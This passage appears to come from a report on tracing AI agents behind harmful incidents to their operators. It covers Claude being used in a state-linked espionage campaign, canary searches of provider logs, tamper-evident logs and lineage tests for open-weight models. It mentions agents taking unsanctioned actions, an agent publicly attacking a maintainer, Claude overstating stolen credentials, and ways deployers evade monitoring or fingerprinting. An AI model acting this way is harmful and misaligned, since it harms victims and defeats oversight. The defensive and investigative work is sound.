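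Only two rows in the table cover incidents that outsiders had to trace without the developer's help, and they offer a rough test. Transluce's cases have a mixed rating. The other row, which has the lowest rating in the table, is about a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after he rejected an agent's code. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, which left it uncertain how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. Two rows prove little, but their ratings are consistent with a selection effect. The wiki has no row, and before OpenAI's acknowledgement it would have been another case of good but disputable attribution. The visa forms came to light after the study's September cut-off, and would have added one more row that relies on a developer's account.

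The low ratings for cause are less vulnerable to selection bias. Developers hold the best evidence about why their models acted, and most rows in the table draw on it. If explanations are this uncertain when the developer cooperates, they are likely to be more uncertain when the developer is unknown or silent.

Counting tests in which nothing went wrong would fix only part of the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Those figures give a rate for the test conditions, which the developers' disclosures do not. They are little help in estimating how often investigators could trace an agent to its developer, because the institute ran the agents itself and knew whose models they were. For a better measure, investigators could take every serious intrusion that hospitals or power companies reported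 in a given period, look for signs of an agent in each, and count how many they could trace to a developer.

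## Tracing a hosted agent to an account

An investigator who finds signs of an agent in a hospital's or power company's records is most likely to trace it if the agent used a hosted model, because the provider normally logs each call under a customer's account. Someone still has to find the right session, and sometimes the provider finds it before any victim asks.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

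In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into other organisations. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. It attributed them to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

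Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, explained to Congress how Anthropic detected the attacks, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic scans usage with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise suspicious requests, and with YARA rules, which are patterns that security staff write to catch known malicious text or code. One of these systems raised an alert within two weeks of the first attack Anthropic could confirm. The attackers used many accounts, and over the next ten days staff mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Such investigations have since become common, and Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers 37 GTG labels.

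The logs also showed how the attackers worked. At the peak Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, too fast for a person to type. Claude read far more than it wrote, so it was probably sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. In one typical sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated from patterns like these that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

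Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. It found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, whose work would appear in its logs only if they also used Claude. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so a session log may appear to show a successful theft when the attempt failed. A provider therefore needs the victim's records to learn what happened.

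Linking the accounts to the Chinese state required a different kind of evidence. In its summary post, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the link but gave no reasons. Graham gave some in testimony, and Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave others in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein said that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and weekends off, and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not disclose all the evidence.

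The office hours are weak evidence. Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, and an impostor could keep the same hours. The holiday would narrow the list of possible countries, but neither Klein's interview nor Graham's prepared statement identifies it, so outsiders can't check it against a calendar. The choice of targets is better evidence, though more than one government would want the files of chemical companies and foreign ministries. The infrastructure could be the strongest clue, if the attackers used servers that earlier investigators had linked to a Chinese group. Anthropic has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge how close the overlap was.

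Critics focused on this lack of detail. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers and traces of their tools. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too. He contrasted Anthropic's report with a recent advisory on Chinese state espionage from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt". Klein replied that Anthropic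 had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This does not help an organisation without such an agreement, such as a hospital.

Outsiders also had no way to catch mistakes. Anthropic first reported in its summary post that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

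Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would more likely build its own system than use an American company's model. She suggested that the attackers may have wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that they chose Claude because it was among the best tools available. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

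Anthropic held the logs, so its case that particular accounts carried out the attacks is strong. Its case against the Chinese state is plausible, but the public has to take most of it on trust. If a similar campaign killed people, a government considering sanctions or retaliation would need to see the withheld evidence and compare it with its own intelligence.

### Planting a signal for the provider to find

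If a provider's monitoring misses an attack, as OpenAI's did during the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim has to start the search for the account responsible. To connect what the victim sees with what the provider sees, Chocron and colleagues propose getting the agent to read something distinctive, called a canary, which the provider can then find in its logs.

Their protocol involves four parties besides the agent. The victim reports the harm. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary and contacts the providers. The provider, which they call the vendor, searches its own logs. The deployer holds the account and controls the agent. It does not have to cooperate, and the provider keeps the request secret from it.

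Suppose that, some nights before the invented blackout, the grid company notices an agent reading tickets in its maintenance portal. The search would go like this:

1. The company reports the agent to the authority, and they work out what it is likely to read next.
2. The authority writes a made-up work-order number, 58203417, into a maintenance ticket.
3. The agent opens the ticket, and the portal records the time as 02:14:07. The authority allows 30 seconds either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
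4. The authority sends the number and the one-minute window to each participating provider.
5. Each provider searches the text that its models received during that minute, across every active session.
6. A provider that finds the number looks up the account behind the session. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the match to the authority, which can use legal process to get the customer's details.

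The authority can plant a canary directly if the agent answers messages or phone calls. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go and plant the canary there. That is fairly easy if the agent keeps returning to one page or is working through a list of employees, and much harder if the authority knows only that the agent attacks power companies. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing.

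It is also safer to plant the canary where only the intruder has reason to look. If the authority plants it on a public web page, a student's research assistant might read it in the same minute, and the authority would have a genuine match to a student who had done nothing wrong.

The work-order number is a lexical canary, an exact string of characters. Lexical canaries are easy to search for, but they can be lost or altered before they reach the model, because speech recognition can transcribe a code wrongly and many agents summarise long documents first. A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as its subject, tone or layout. In a phone call, it could be the caller's worried tone and repeated mentions of a late delivery, which can still reach the model if the wording changes.

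Many callers are worried about deliveries, so one semantic canary cannot identify a session. The authority picks several at random from a longer list and keeps the selection secret from the deployer. The provider runs a classifier over each session in the window, counts how many of the chosen properties appear, and returns the sessions that reach a set number, with the best matches first. Chocron and colleagues recommend lexical canaries when the deployer is not trying to hide, and semantic ones when it might be.

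### How often the search finds the right session

In the experiments, exact search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking exercises. The difficulty was getting the string to the model. Ordinary programs that extract text from web pages kept nearly all of the eight best-performing visible canaries. When a language model extracted the text, each of the eight still got through more than 60 per cent of the time.

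For semantic canaries, Chocron and colleagues planted five properties at a time in three settings:

| Setting | Material | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | False matches among unmarked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Twelve-turn chats written by a language model | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% of 180,000 |
| Web pages | Real English pages from a public web archive | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% of about 200,000 |
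| Hacking exercises | An agent attempting 15 purpose-built web challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% of 150 |

The provider can reduce false matches by requiring more properties, but it will then miss more of the sessions it is trying to find. When the researchers required all five properties on web pages, false matches fell to 2.0 per cent and detection to 86.3 per cent. When they planted nine properties in a conversation and required six, false matches fell to 0.2 per cent and detection to 79 per cent.

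These rates may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze, and the researchers did not test unmarked items of the same length. They also chose the classifier's sensitivity for the hacking exercises after seeing the results, and 150 unmarked sessions are too few for a precise error rate. When a deployer worked against the method, detection was lower, and in some of the conversation tests it was much lower.

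A small error rate also produces many false matches at a large provider. If a million sessions are active in the window, 1.5 per cent is 15,000 sessions and 0.2 per cent is 2,000. The authority could repeat the search with different properties at another time and keep only the accounts that match twice. But some innocent accounts would match again, such as one belonging to a call centre whose customers are often worried about deliveries.

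The arithmetic looks much better on paper. Suppose a million sessions are active and the authority plants eight signals, each of which could take any of ten equally likely values. Assume also that the signals are independent, so that knowing one value says nothing about the others. The chance that an unrelated session has all eight is one in ten, multiplied together eight times, or one in 100 million. The expected number of chance matches is therefore:

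1,000,000 × (1/10)^8 = 0.01

The authority would see about one chance match in every hundred searches. The calculation would be the same if each session contained a random eight-digit number, such as 58203417. The independence assumption is safe for a random number because the authority can draw each digit separately.

Many properties of ordinary text, by contrast, tend to occur together. A government web page is likely to have a formal tone, a plain layout and a long menu. If the eight signals form four pairs whose members always occur together, the session has to match only four independent values, and the expected number of chance matches rises from 0.01 to 100. Tolerating lost signals also increases chance matches. With eight independent signals, accepting any six would give about 23.

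Chocron and colleagues selected properties that were neither very rare nor very common. They warn that this does not show how often the properties appear together, so they measured false matches directly. In the hacking exercises, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of its 28 properties in sessions where nobody had planted any. A semantic match is therefore a reason to investigate an account, and they recommend that the provider review it before acting.

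The computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In a test with between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions, the time for an exact search grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the log as tokens (the chunks of text the model reads) was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. A million sessions would be 77 times the largest test, but an exact search of that size is probably manageable because the provider can divide it among many machines. Semantic search needs more computation because a classifier has to process every session.

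### Where the method stops working

A canary has to reach the agent while it is still active. The hypothetical blackout took three minutes, so an authority that heard about it the next morning would be too late to plant one.

The victim might still have a string to search for. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long string as a lexical canary if it is unique among the texts that models read in that window. A grid company could therefore put a new random number in every reply its systems send and record which reply carried which number. Web servers often attach a number like this already, but usually in a part of the reply that an agent's software may not pass to the model, so putting it in the visible text would be more reliable. The company could then ask for a search weeks later, if the logs still existed.

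Chocron and colleagues also assume that the provider searches faithfully, and they exclude compromised providers and those that collude with the deployer. This seriously limits the method when the provider is itself a suspect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to no customer, so OpenAI would have found them only by searching its own internal tests, and nobody outside could have checked whether it had searched them.

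Finally, the method cannot reach a model that the deployer runs on its own computers, because no provider receives the text.

### Identifiers and tamper-evident logs

An agent could instead carry a digital identity that the services it visits can check. If the agents on the German wiki had carried verified identifiers, the moderator could have complained to OpenAI on the first day.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes several standards that could support this. A decentralized identifier is a unique name that its owner can prove cryptographically without a central registry. SPIFFE gives a cryptographic identity to running software instead of to a person. Under Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, each agent publishes an "agent card" listing its abilities and how other agents should authenticate to it. But Kurtz and Krawiecka note that the protocol still lacks a cryptographically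 verifiable record of which agent delegated a task to which. If the contractor's agent had passed the breaker job to another firm's agent, the grid company might trace the second agent and never learn about the first. US standards are at an early stage, since the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a government body, began its project on agent identity only in 2026.

Identifiers need wide adoption, which means that deployers have to attach them, someone has to issue them and vouch for the names behind them, and websites have to check them. An agent without an identifier can still act anonymously on any website that doesn't turn it away, and few websites will want to turn such agents away while most agents have no identifier. Identifiers would therefore first help trace careless deployers, who have no reason to hide. A thief can also use a stolen identifier, as with a stolen account.

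Tamper-evident logs deal with a different problem, which is whether anyone has altered the records since the incident. They usually rely on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If one character of the text changes, so does the fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, the computer calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry together with the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint 3 = hash(entry 3 + fingerprint 2)

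Suppose the contractor edits entry 2 after the blackout to make it look as if an employee had approved the agent's command. Fingerprint 2 no longer matches the entry, and if the contractor replaces it, fingerprint 3 no longer matches either. But the contractor could recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, so the chain is weak evidence while one party holds all of it. The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator, every hour. A rewritten chain will then not match the fingerprints the regulator holds. The regulator can store them without seeing any of the log's contents.

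A developer's account of an incident would be easier to trust if an outsider held cryptographic fingerprints of the developer's logs. If an outsider had held hourly fingerprints of OpenAI's logs since May, investigators could have confirmed that nobody rewrote the logs after the July intrusion. The fingerprints would not have revealed events that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start.

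The three methods do different jobs, and a serious investigation might use all of them:

| Method | What it adds | Who must adopt it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search | Links an agent's visit to a session and an account | Providers, and an authority they trust | The provider searches everyone's sessions in the window |
| Agent identifier | Names the deployer at once, without a search | Deployers, an issuer, and the services that agents visit | Services can follow an agent, and perhaps its user, from site to site |
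| Tamper-evident log | Exposes later changes to the records | Whoever keeps the log, and an outsider to hold fingerprints | Little beyond that of the log itself |

A company can start a hash-chained log with the help of only one outsider, who holds the fingerprints. But following events across many companies may require a regulator to impose a common format, as US regulators did for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.

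### The privacy objection

People tell AI models about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and companies give them source code and details of unreleased products. To have records in case a customer causes a disaster, a provider has to store this information for millions of customers who never will. Thieves can steal the records, and courts and governments can demand them.

Canary searches add a danger of political surveillance, because they let an authority find out which account read a certain text at a certain time. Police could use that to trace an attack on a power grid, but a repressive government could plant a canary in a banned article and ask which customers' assistants had opened it. Chocron and colleagues propose running the search inside the provider, so the authority never sees unrelated sessions. The provider would accept requests only from approved bodies with a legitimate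 reason, limit the number of requests and record them for audit. These safeguards work reasonably well where a provider can refuse a request and a court will back it, but offer little protection elsewhere.

To reveal less, an agent could identify itself to websites with a code that only the issuer can connect to a name, just as the police can look up a car's owner from its number plate but other drivers can't. The agent could use a different code on each site so that the sites can't combine their records.

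The main choice about logs is how long to keep them. Anthropic's 30-day default would have been too short for a victim like Services Australia, which waited 84 days for a warning. Keeping every conversation for a year would solve that problem but greatly reduce everyone else's privacy. A provider could instead keep logs briefly by default, and seal a copy of all sessions from a narrow time window as soon as it hears of a serious incident. For the blackout, it would have to preserve only a few minutes of other people's conversations, and nobody would need to open them until an authority had something to search for. This works only if the victim contacts the right provider before the logs are deleted, so the warning would have to go to all the large providers at once.

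A provider can delete the text of an old entry in a hash chain but keep its fingerprint, and investigators can still verify the rest of the chain. If the customer or the victim has kept a copy of the entry, investigators can use the fingerprint to confirm that the copy is genuine. The provider should mix a random number into each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry by guessing.

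Some customers have agreed terms under which the provider stores nothing, many for good reasons such as a duty of confidentiality to patients or clients. A canary search cannot find their sessions unless the provider keeps the text for at least a few hours. If providers insist on that, some of these customers will move to open-weight models on their own computers, where providers cannot search their sessions at all.

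## Open-weight models and the 2001 anthrax inquiry

If the blackout agent ran on an open-weight model, there may be no provider's log to search and no account to suspend. Anyone can download such a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) and run it on their own computers without the developer seeing. The deployer may have kept logs, but could delete them. Investigators would still have the grid company's records and the usual leads in a hacking case, such as network addresses and payments for rented machines. They could also try to identify the model.

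The model's name would be little help in tracing its origin. People routinely fine-tune, merge or compress open-weight models and publish the results under new names. Some also misdescribe what they publish. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) cites Llama3-V, a reworked public model that its makers claimed to have trained from scratch. Researchers have therefore developed lineage tests, which look for a model fingerprint, a measurable trait that a modified model inherits from its ancestor.

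### Comparing parameters

If the police seize the machine that ran the agent and find the model on its disk, they can compare the file's hash with those of public models. An exact copy will have the same hash as the original, but identifying a modified copy requires a test that allows for differences between the files.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, propose one for the design that most language models use. Such a model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to a running representation of the text. In the simplest case, a block computes its correction with two matrices (grids of numbers), one for the input and one for the output. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two matrices and split the product, M, into two parts:

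M = c × I + E

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c is the average of M's diagonal entries. Training gives every model of this design a noticeable c × I part, which therefore can't distinguish one family from another. The remainder, E, differs between models that started training from different random numbers, and it largely persists through fine-tuning and compression. The test measures how closely two models' remainders align in each block and averages the results. Related models score near 1 and unrelated models score near 0.

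The test also works on some disguised models. Someone could reorder a model's internal units, or double the numbers in one matrix and halve those in the other, without changing the model's answers. Either change can make a parameter-by-parameter comparison unreliable, but the product M stays the same, and so does the score.

In the experiments, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, but the conditions were easy. The two models must have the same number of blocks and the same width, and the language models in the main experiment had only about 30 million parameters. The threshold for a match is the highest score among independently trained models. With seven such models for comparison, the method formally guarantees only that an unrelated model has at most a one-in-eight chance of passing. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would require 999 independently trained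 models of the same shape, and far fewer exist for most designs. The real error rate is probably much lower because the related and unrelated pairs' scores were so far apart, but an expert witness would have to defend that conclusion as a judgement.

Other tests aim for finer distinctions. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes between unrelated models, models from the same series, and models built on the same base. The difference between the last two could matter to a court, because a match to a series would suggest a developer, while a match to a base would point to one particular release.

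### Comparing outputs

Without the parameters, investigators can only query the model and compare its outputs with those of models it may be derived from. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that such tests perform much worse than tests that use the parameters.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a way to test whether a suspect model descends from another model by comparing their wrong answers. Shared right answers prove little, but shared unusual wrong answers are suspicious, as they would be in an exam. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and looks for those on which the possible ancestor confidently chooses the same wrong option even when the options are reordered. It also prefers wrong answers that an unrelated model does not share. The 40 best questions form the fingerprint. The method then puts each question to the suspect model with its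 four options in four different orders, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the ancestor's.

In one example, the ancestor was the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B. A version of it trained to follow instructions gave the same answer as the ancestor to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10. When the researchers picked questions at random, the trained version matched the ancestor on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

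| Test | Material | Pairs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (Thakur and Khoury) | Toy networks | 52 | Perfect separation |
| Parameters (Thakur and Khoury) | Language models of about 30 million parameters | 45 | Perfect separation |
| Parameters (Thakur and Khoury) | Public models with the same design as Meta's LLaMA-2 | 10 | All 3 relatives and 7 unrelated models identified |
| Outputs (Zhang and colleagues) | Public models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 770 | 87.8% of related pairs found, with 1% false matches |
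| Outputs (Zhang and colleagues) | Similar models under varied prompts and settings | 1,260 | 93.5% of related pairs found, with 1% false matches |

As investigators make more comparisons, they should expect more false matches, as in a canary search. If they compare the suspect model with 200 public models at the 1 per cent false-match rate, they should expect about two false matches.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reported that its method beat earlier ones in a test on five base models and about 700 suspects. When Zhang and colleagues re-tested the method, it scored 0.516 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three other methods scored between 0.556 and 0.665, and Stemma scored 0.967. Much of the difference came from the format of the questions, because many suspects received them in a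 chat format and their ancestors did not. When both received the same plain format, one of the older methods scored 0.988 and Stemma scored 0.965, though Stemma still found more relatives at the 1 per cent error rate.

After a disaster, the more basic limitation is that investigators must be able to question the model. They could put the multiple-choice questions to a service that was still running or an agent that still answered messages, but not to an agent that shut down a grid in three minutes and then went offline. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the model to evade the test. Their questions come from a public collection, so a careful attacker could retrain the model to answer them differently. They say that their scores should never be the sole basis for attribution.

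The two kinds of test can also disagree without either being wrong. A distilled model starts from fresh parameters and learns by imitating another model's answers. Thakur and Khoury count it as unrelated to that model because it inherited no parameters, while Zhang and colleagues count it as a relative. A report that called two models "related" would need to tell the court whether one inherited the other's parameters or learned from its answers.

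At best, either test identifies an ancestor of the model, but not who modified the model or who ran it. The parameter test cannot even determine which of two related models came first. A match to a popular public model may leave investigators with hundreds of thousands of people who could have downloaded it, whereas a match to an unpublished version on one company's server might leave them with a dozen. Someone who wanted to frame China for the blackout could download a Chinese model and use it in the attack, and an accurate lineage test would then support the false story.

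### The flask and the suspects

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Allah is great". For years investigators did not know whether a state, a terrorist group or a single person had sent them.

Scientists soon identified the spores as the Ames strain, which 15 American and three foreign laboratories held. That was roughly like identifying a popular base model. When a technician grew the spores, a few colonies looked different from the rest, and these led to a narrower match. FBI contractors linked the differences to mutations and developed tests for four of them. The FBI collected 1,070 Ames samples from laboratories and found all four mutations in eight samples. Laboratory records connected all eight to RMR-1029,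 a flask at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland.

This took until 2007, and it still left many people who might have taken spores from the flask. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 14 people had access to the laboratory suite that held the flask in the two months of the attacks. Since the flask's creation in 1997, 131 people had had access to that suite and 246 had had access to a suite in a second building, though some people may be on both lists. At an outside laboratory that had received some of the spores, 42 people had entered the room where the spores were stored.

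The FBI settled on Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist who kept the flask, because of other evidence. He had spent 31 hours alone in the suite on evenings and weekends in September 2001, compared with less than nine hours from January to July, and could not give a work-related reason. The envelopes came from a batch that post offices in his area had sold. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and recovered afterwards. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the case against him.

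The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 but did not prove the link, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's culture. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments to test this in 2007, but nobody carried them out.

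The Department of Justice ruled out others with access partly because they lacked the skill to grow and dry the spores, or had not been alone in the laboratory long enough to do so. In its review, the National Research Council also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time needed, and put the time at anywhere from two or three days to several months. This weakens the process of elimination, but does not affect the evidence from the envelopes or Ivins's own unexplained hours.

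GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit for Congress, judged the genetic tests generally valid but criticised the FBI for weak controls on sampling and for giving no measure of uncertainty. It took no position on who was guilty. According to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*, one of the tests missed its target mutation 43 per cent of the time. If the test performed that badly on the collected samples, more than eight of them could have had all four mutations.

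The Department of Justice answered in *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* that the investigation as a whole had decided the case, with science supplying leads. This fairly describes how investigators came to suspect Ivins, but it is a weaker defence of the department's earlier statement that the flask had been "conclusively identified" as the source, because that was a scientific claim.

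Before the genetic results came in, suspicion had fallen on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army institute who had once had access to the Ames strain. He had given presentations about anthrax sent by post, and had filled prescriptions for an anthrax antibiotic shortly before each mailing. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly named him as a person of interest, as ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million* (2008) recounts. The presentations and prescriptions had innocent explanations, since biodefence trainers commonly used such presentations and Hatfill had a persistent sinus infection. He had also left the institute two years before the attacks and had never had access to the suite where the flask was kept.

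Hatfill sued over leaks to the press. In 2008 the government denied liability but agreed to pay him $2.825 million and buy him an annuity of $150,000 a year, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs, on Department's Settlement* (2008). The annuity runs for 20 years, bringing the total to about $5.8 million, according to ABA Journal's *Scientist to Get $5.8M Settlement from DOJ in Anthrax Case*. Willman's *Leaks, Focus on Single Suspect Undercut Anthrax Probe* (2008) cites investigators who said that leaks and an early fixation on one suspect had damaged the inquiry.

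### How far the comparison goes

The anthrax case's most useful lesson for AI is that a material match identifies a source, but investigators still need evidence about people to find the culprit. Hatfill's case shows that this evidence can mislead, since a skilled person with access can look guilty for a long time. The match to the flask helped to clear him, and a lineage test could similarly clear a company whose model was not involved in an attack.

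A match between parameters could be stronger evidence than the anthrax match in one respect. The same few mutations can plausibly arise twice, but two separately trained models are very unlikely to end up with the same pattern across millions of numbers. In Thakur and Khoury's small language models, the average similarity between unrelated models was 0.0015. Output tests are more likely to find coincidental matches, because developers train on much of the same web text and their models can pick up the same mistakes.

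Establishing who had access would be much harder in an open-weight case. The Army institute had door records, laboratory notebooks and a list of vaccinated staff, and the FBI still needed years to work through them. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who has a copy of a public model, and people can pass copies on privately. In the blackout, investigators would have to find a suspect through the rented server, the payments and the stolen login, then use the lineage test to check the suspect's computer. The National Research Council could not confirm that the FBI had samples from every laboratory with the Ames strain, and the investigators' collection of reference models would also have gaps, because it would miss versions that people had modified in private.

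### Should the original developer answer for it?

Suppose the lineage test succeeds and shows that the agent's model descends from one that a large laboratory published two years earlier. Some unknown person removed its safeguards before using it against the grid, so the laboratory is the only party anyone can name.

One argument for holding the laboratory responsible is that the misuse was foreseeable. Developers know that people fine-tune open-weight models to stop them refusing dangerous requests, which is enough notice under Thompson's "should have known" standard. Another is that the laboratory knowingly gave up control. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't recall them or correct a fault in the copies, so its last chance to prevent harm is before release.

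The laboratory can respond that someone else modified the model, gave it tools and chose the target. Courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a careless act and the damage. They are less willing to do so when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. For example, a decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked may have to pay for what a burglar takes. The legal question then becomes whether publishing the model was careless.

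The benefits of openness matter here. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to read its attack log, and Zhang and colleagues built their lineage test on 56 public models. If developers were liable for everything that strangers did with a published model, many would stop publishing, and small firms and universities would depend on a few providers. But this argument supports openness in general better than it supports any particular release, because a laboratory can publish most of its models and hold back one that can attack a power grid.

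Developers also argue that an attacker could have used another model. If equally capable models were already public, the release added little danger, which is relevant to fault. Predicting that a competitor would soon have published something similar is a much weaker defense, because it is the excuse Thompson rejects.

Responsibility depends largely on where the harmful ability came from. If the original model could already have planned the attack and the modifier only stopped it from refusing, the laboratory released the dangerous ability. If the modifier trained it on private data about breaker controls, more of the responsibility shifts to the modifier. A lineage test cannot distinguish these cases, but investigators can compare how the original and modified models perform on the same simulated grid. They don't need the developer's permission because the original is public, whereas the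 provider of a hosted model may have withdrawn it.

It is probably fairest to judge the developer by what it did before release. A laboratory can remove the safeguards itself and test whether the model is able to attack a simulated grid. It would have a good defence if it tested carefully and found no such ability, but little defence if it found the ability and published the model anyway. A laboratory that never ran the test should not benefit from its ignorance, since it knew that others would remove the safeguards.

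## The 2010 Flash Crash and the audit trail that followed

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Every trade on a US exchange passes through a licensed firm that knows whose account it came from, so financial regulators usually start in a better position than the anthrax investigators, who had to work out who might have had access to a single flask. Even so, regulators needed almost five months to publish a full account of the crash, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

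### What happened on 6 May

Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. Schapiro (2010) told Congress in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell from 10,446 at 2:42 p.m. to 9,873 five minutes later, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. More than 400 points of the day's 1,000-point fall came before 2:42, although the whole fall is often said to have taken a few minutes. Some shares fell much further than the index. Procter & Gamble lost about 36 per cent, and one share that had opened above $40 briefly traded at a penny.

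The trouble seems to have started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall. At 2:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's selling program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

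High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon sold, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

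This mattered because the selling program used trading volume to gauge how much it could sell. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program aimed to sell 4,500 in the next. If the fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000, it aimed to sell 9,000, even though no new buyer had arrived. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this feedback sped up the sale and probably made the price fall further.

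Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many shares kept falling. Stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level, kept triggering after most buyers had withdrawn. Some of these shares sold at "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy at a penny that dealers post and never expect anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities.

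### Why the account took almost five months

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash. Twelve days after it, their staff published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which offers six working hypotheses and warns that the process for collecting data was "neither standardized nor fully automated". The final report came out on 30 September.

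The crash was hard to reconstruct partly because investors had made more than 17 million share trades between 2 and 3 p.m. alone. The records were also scattered across several exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, which each kept an audit trail in its own format. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) explains that it was impractical to follow an order that one market had passed to another or that a broker had split up, and that the trails often omitted the customer. Regulators could also ask brokers for trading records known as blue sheets, but these covered only completed trades and didn't include their times. Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* reports that dozens of regulators took four months to reconstruct the trading, and that some of the data was inaccurate.

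The brokers' clocks also did not match. FINRA's rules at the time let a broker's clock differ from official time by up to a second. With 17 million trades in an hour, an average second contained about 4,700, so a one-second error could put thousands of trades in the wrong order and make it hard to establish which firm sold first.

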